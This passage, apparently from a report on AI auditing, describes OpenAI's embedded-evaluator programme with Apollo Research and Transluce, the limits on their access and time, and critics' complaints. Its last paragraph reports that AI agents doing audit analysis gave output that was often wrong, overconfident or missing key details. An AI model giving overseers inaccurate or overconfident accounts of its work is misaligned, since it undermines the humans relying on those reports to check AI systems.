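Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but says it falls short of the employee-level access Altman pledged. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo Research can talk to and may withhold information to protect security or intellectual property, though it has agreed not to hide data just because they are unfavourable. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. According to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist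 yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

OpenAI agreed to let Apollo Research publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Casper and colleagues had asked for this in 2024, because readers can't interpret an audit without knowing what access the auditor had.

Auditors also need enough time to use their access. Apollo Research's team of six has four months, and Transluce has six weeks. After the Hugging Face attack, three outside researchers had six days in total at OpenAI. They had so much material to review that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.
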